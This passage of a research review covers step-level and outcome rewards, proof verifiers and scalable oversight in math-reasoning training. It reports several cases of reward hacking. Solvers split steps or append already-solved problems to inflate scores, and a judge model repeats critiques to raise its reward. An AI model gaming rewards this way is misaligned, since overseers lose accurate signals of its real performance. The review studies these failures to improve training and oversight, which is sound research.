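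Cheng and colleagues value a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of summing the step scores. Ten safe steps then earn no more than one, so a solver gains nothing by piling them up. Training collapsed almost at once with sums, but with the minimum it matched training on final answers in 30% as many updates. The minimum doesn't by itself reward finishing a solution, however, and they also saw solvers cut their responses to one step or none. Their best solver trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B also received final-answer rewards on a tenth of the data.

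Averaging step scores has a different weakness, because solvers can raise the average by adding correct steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes solvers that split simple operations into many small steps. A five-step solution with one error has 80% correct steps. Splitting each of the four correct steps into four makes 16 of 17 correct, or 94%, although the error remains. Some solvers in the same study failed the given problem and then appended another that was already solved, and the reward model gave the whole response full marks.

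Verifiers can exploit rewards too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge model was rewarded when its critiques resembled human ones. It learned to repeat the same critique many times, which raised its reward while its verdicts got worse.

### Comparing step and outcome rewards

Outcome rewards have their own weakness on hard problems. GRPO, a common training method, has the solver attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time.

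*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only in that situation. When some attempts succeed and others fail, final answers alone decide the reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) instead mixes the two kinds of reward on every problem. The first two rows of the table give results from *VeriGate*, averaged over six test sets, and the last row gives results from *Reward Granularity in RLVR* on GSM8K.

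| Solver | Outcome reward | Step reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8 | 10.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 40.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53.8 | 63.7 | 57.4 |

In the first two rows, the step reward is the product of a PRM's scores. This reward badly damaged the smaller solver. Combining the rewards helped, but less than the paper's abstract suggests. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative gains. The 12%, for the 7B solver, comes largely from a 50% gain on AIME, a set of 30 contest problems, where the solver went from two right answers to three.

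Agrawal and colleagues also found that the product reward encouraged reward hacking. On hard problems, the solver's PRM scores rose quickly while its accuracy barely changed. Its solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14, so the solver had adapted less to the training PRM. It still solved under 2% of these problems, and Math-Shepherd's PRM is unreliable on hard mathematics, so the scores aren't good evidence of better reasoning.

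When Gan and colleagues trained a solver with a similar rule, their own PRM raised its average accuracy from 63.0 without a PRM to 65.4. The whole gain again came from AIME, since the average over the other five test sets fell slightly. Using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM instead gave 63.3, practically no improvement, and using a PRM trained only on their step labels lowered accuracy to 59.0.

The 0.5B solver is the exception, because step rewards alone gave it the best accuracy. But Palandye and colleagues derived those rewards by comparing each step with the calculations in the reference solution instead of using a PRM. This comparison gave the solver far more reliable information than a PRM could. They ran each experiment once.

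Better answers also didn't mean better reasoning. On 45 problems that the team examined more closely, 22% of the reasoning was valid after training on step rewards, compared with 40% after training on outcome rewards. The solver trained on step rewards wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Training on a mixture of the two rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, produced valid reasoning 60% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were so few problems, but they suggest that a solver can earn rewards for individual steps without connecting them into an argument.

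### A proof verifier as the reward

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs using a verifier as the reward. They report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. This qualifies the earlier DeepSeek result, because a model may learn to reach answers by checking its own work without learning to judge a proof.

Their experts gave each proof a single grade: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to describe any problems and predict the grade s. Its reward for a prediction s′ was

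1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy.

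The proof writer then had to produce a proof and assess it. Its reward weighted the proof's grade at 0.76 and the accuracy of the assessment at 0.24. A perfect proof that the writer called perfect earned 1. A proof with a fatal flaw earned 0.24 if the writer described the flaw accurately and 0 if the writer claimed the proof was correct. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

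As the writer improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find, so the team needed new labels. For each new proof, they collected many critiques and had the meta-verifier check them. Confirmed problems lowered the grade, and a proof with no confirmed problems got a 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. With heavy use of repeated checking, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, according to the team's experts.

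DeepSeekMath-V2 combines features of process and outcome supervision. Experts graded whole proofs, as in outcome supervision, but the grades depended on whether every step was sound. The verifier was also rewarded for finding real errors, as judged by a meta-verifier, though nobody had to number the steps. This avoids having to define a step, which the DeepSeek-R1 team had found difficult, and it works where there is no final answer to check.

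### Supervising a solver as strong as the verifier

Zheng and colleagues present ProcessBench as a step towards scalable oversight, but its solutions come from models weaker than the best verifiers. To oversee frontier systems, a verifier must check a solver at least as capable as itself.

That is possible only if finding an error is easier than avoiding it. Shao and colleagues argue that repeated checking can preserve such an advantage, because each check is another chance to notice a flaw. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it can never recognize 5% of the flaws, no number of checks will reduce the miss rate below 5%.

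Even a low rate of accepting flawed proofs matters on hard problems, because most attempts are wrong. Suppose a solver is right one time in ten, and the verifier accepts 95% of its sound proofs and 5% of its flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the verifier accepts 95 sound ones and 45 flawed ones, so about a third of those it accepts are wrong. Training the solver on these verdicts could reinforce the flaws that the verifier misses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

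Testing such a verifier is also hard, because someone has to know the right answers. ProcessBench discarded disputed solutions, some of which may have been too hard for its experts to judge. Overseers would most need a model's help with solutions like these.

Models can help experts by pointing out possible errors, as Shao and colleagues' verifier did before it replaced the graders. Confirming a reported error is usually easier than finding one. But an error that neither the models nor the experts notice will still be labeled "correct", and a verifier that finds it will lose marks. Inserted errors avoid this problem but may not resemble the mistakes that a strong solver makes. Research papers that their authors later corrected are a more realistic test, but one limited to the errors that somebody eventually found.
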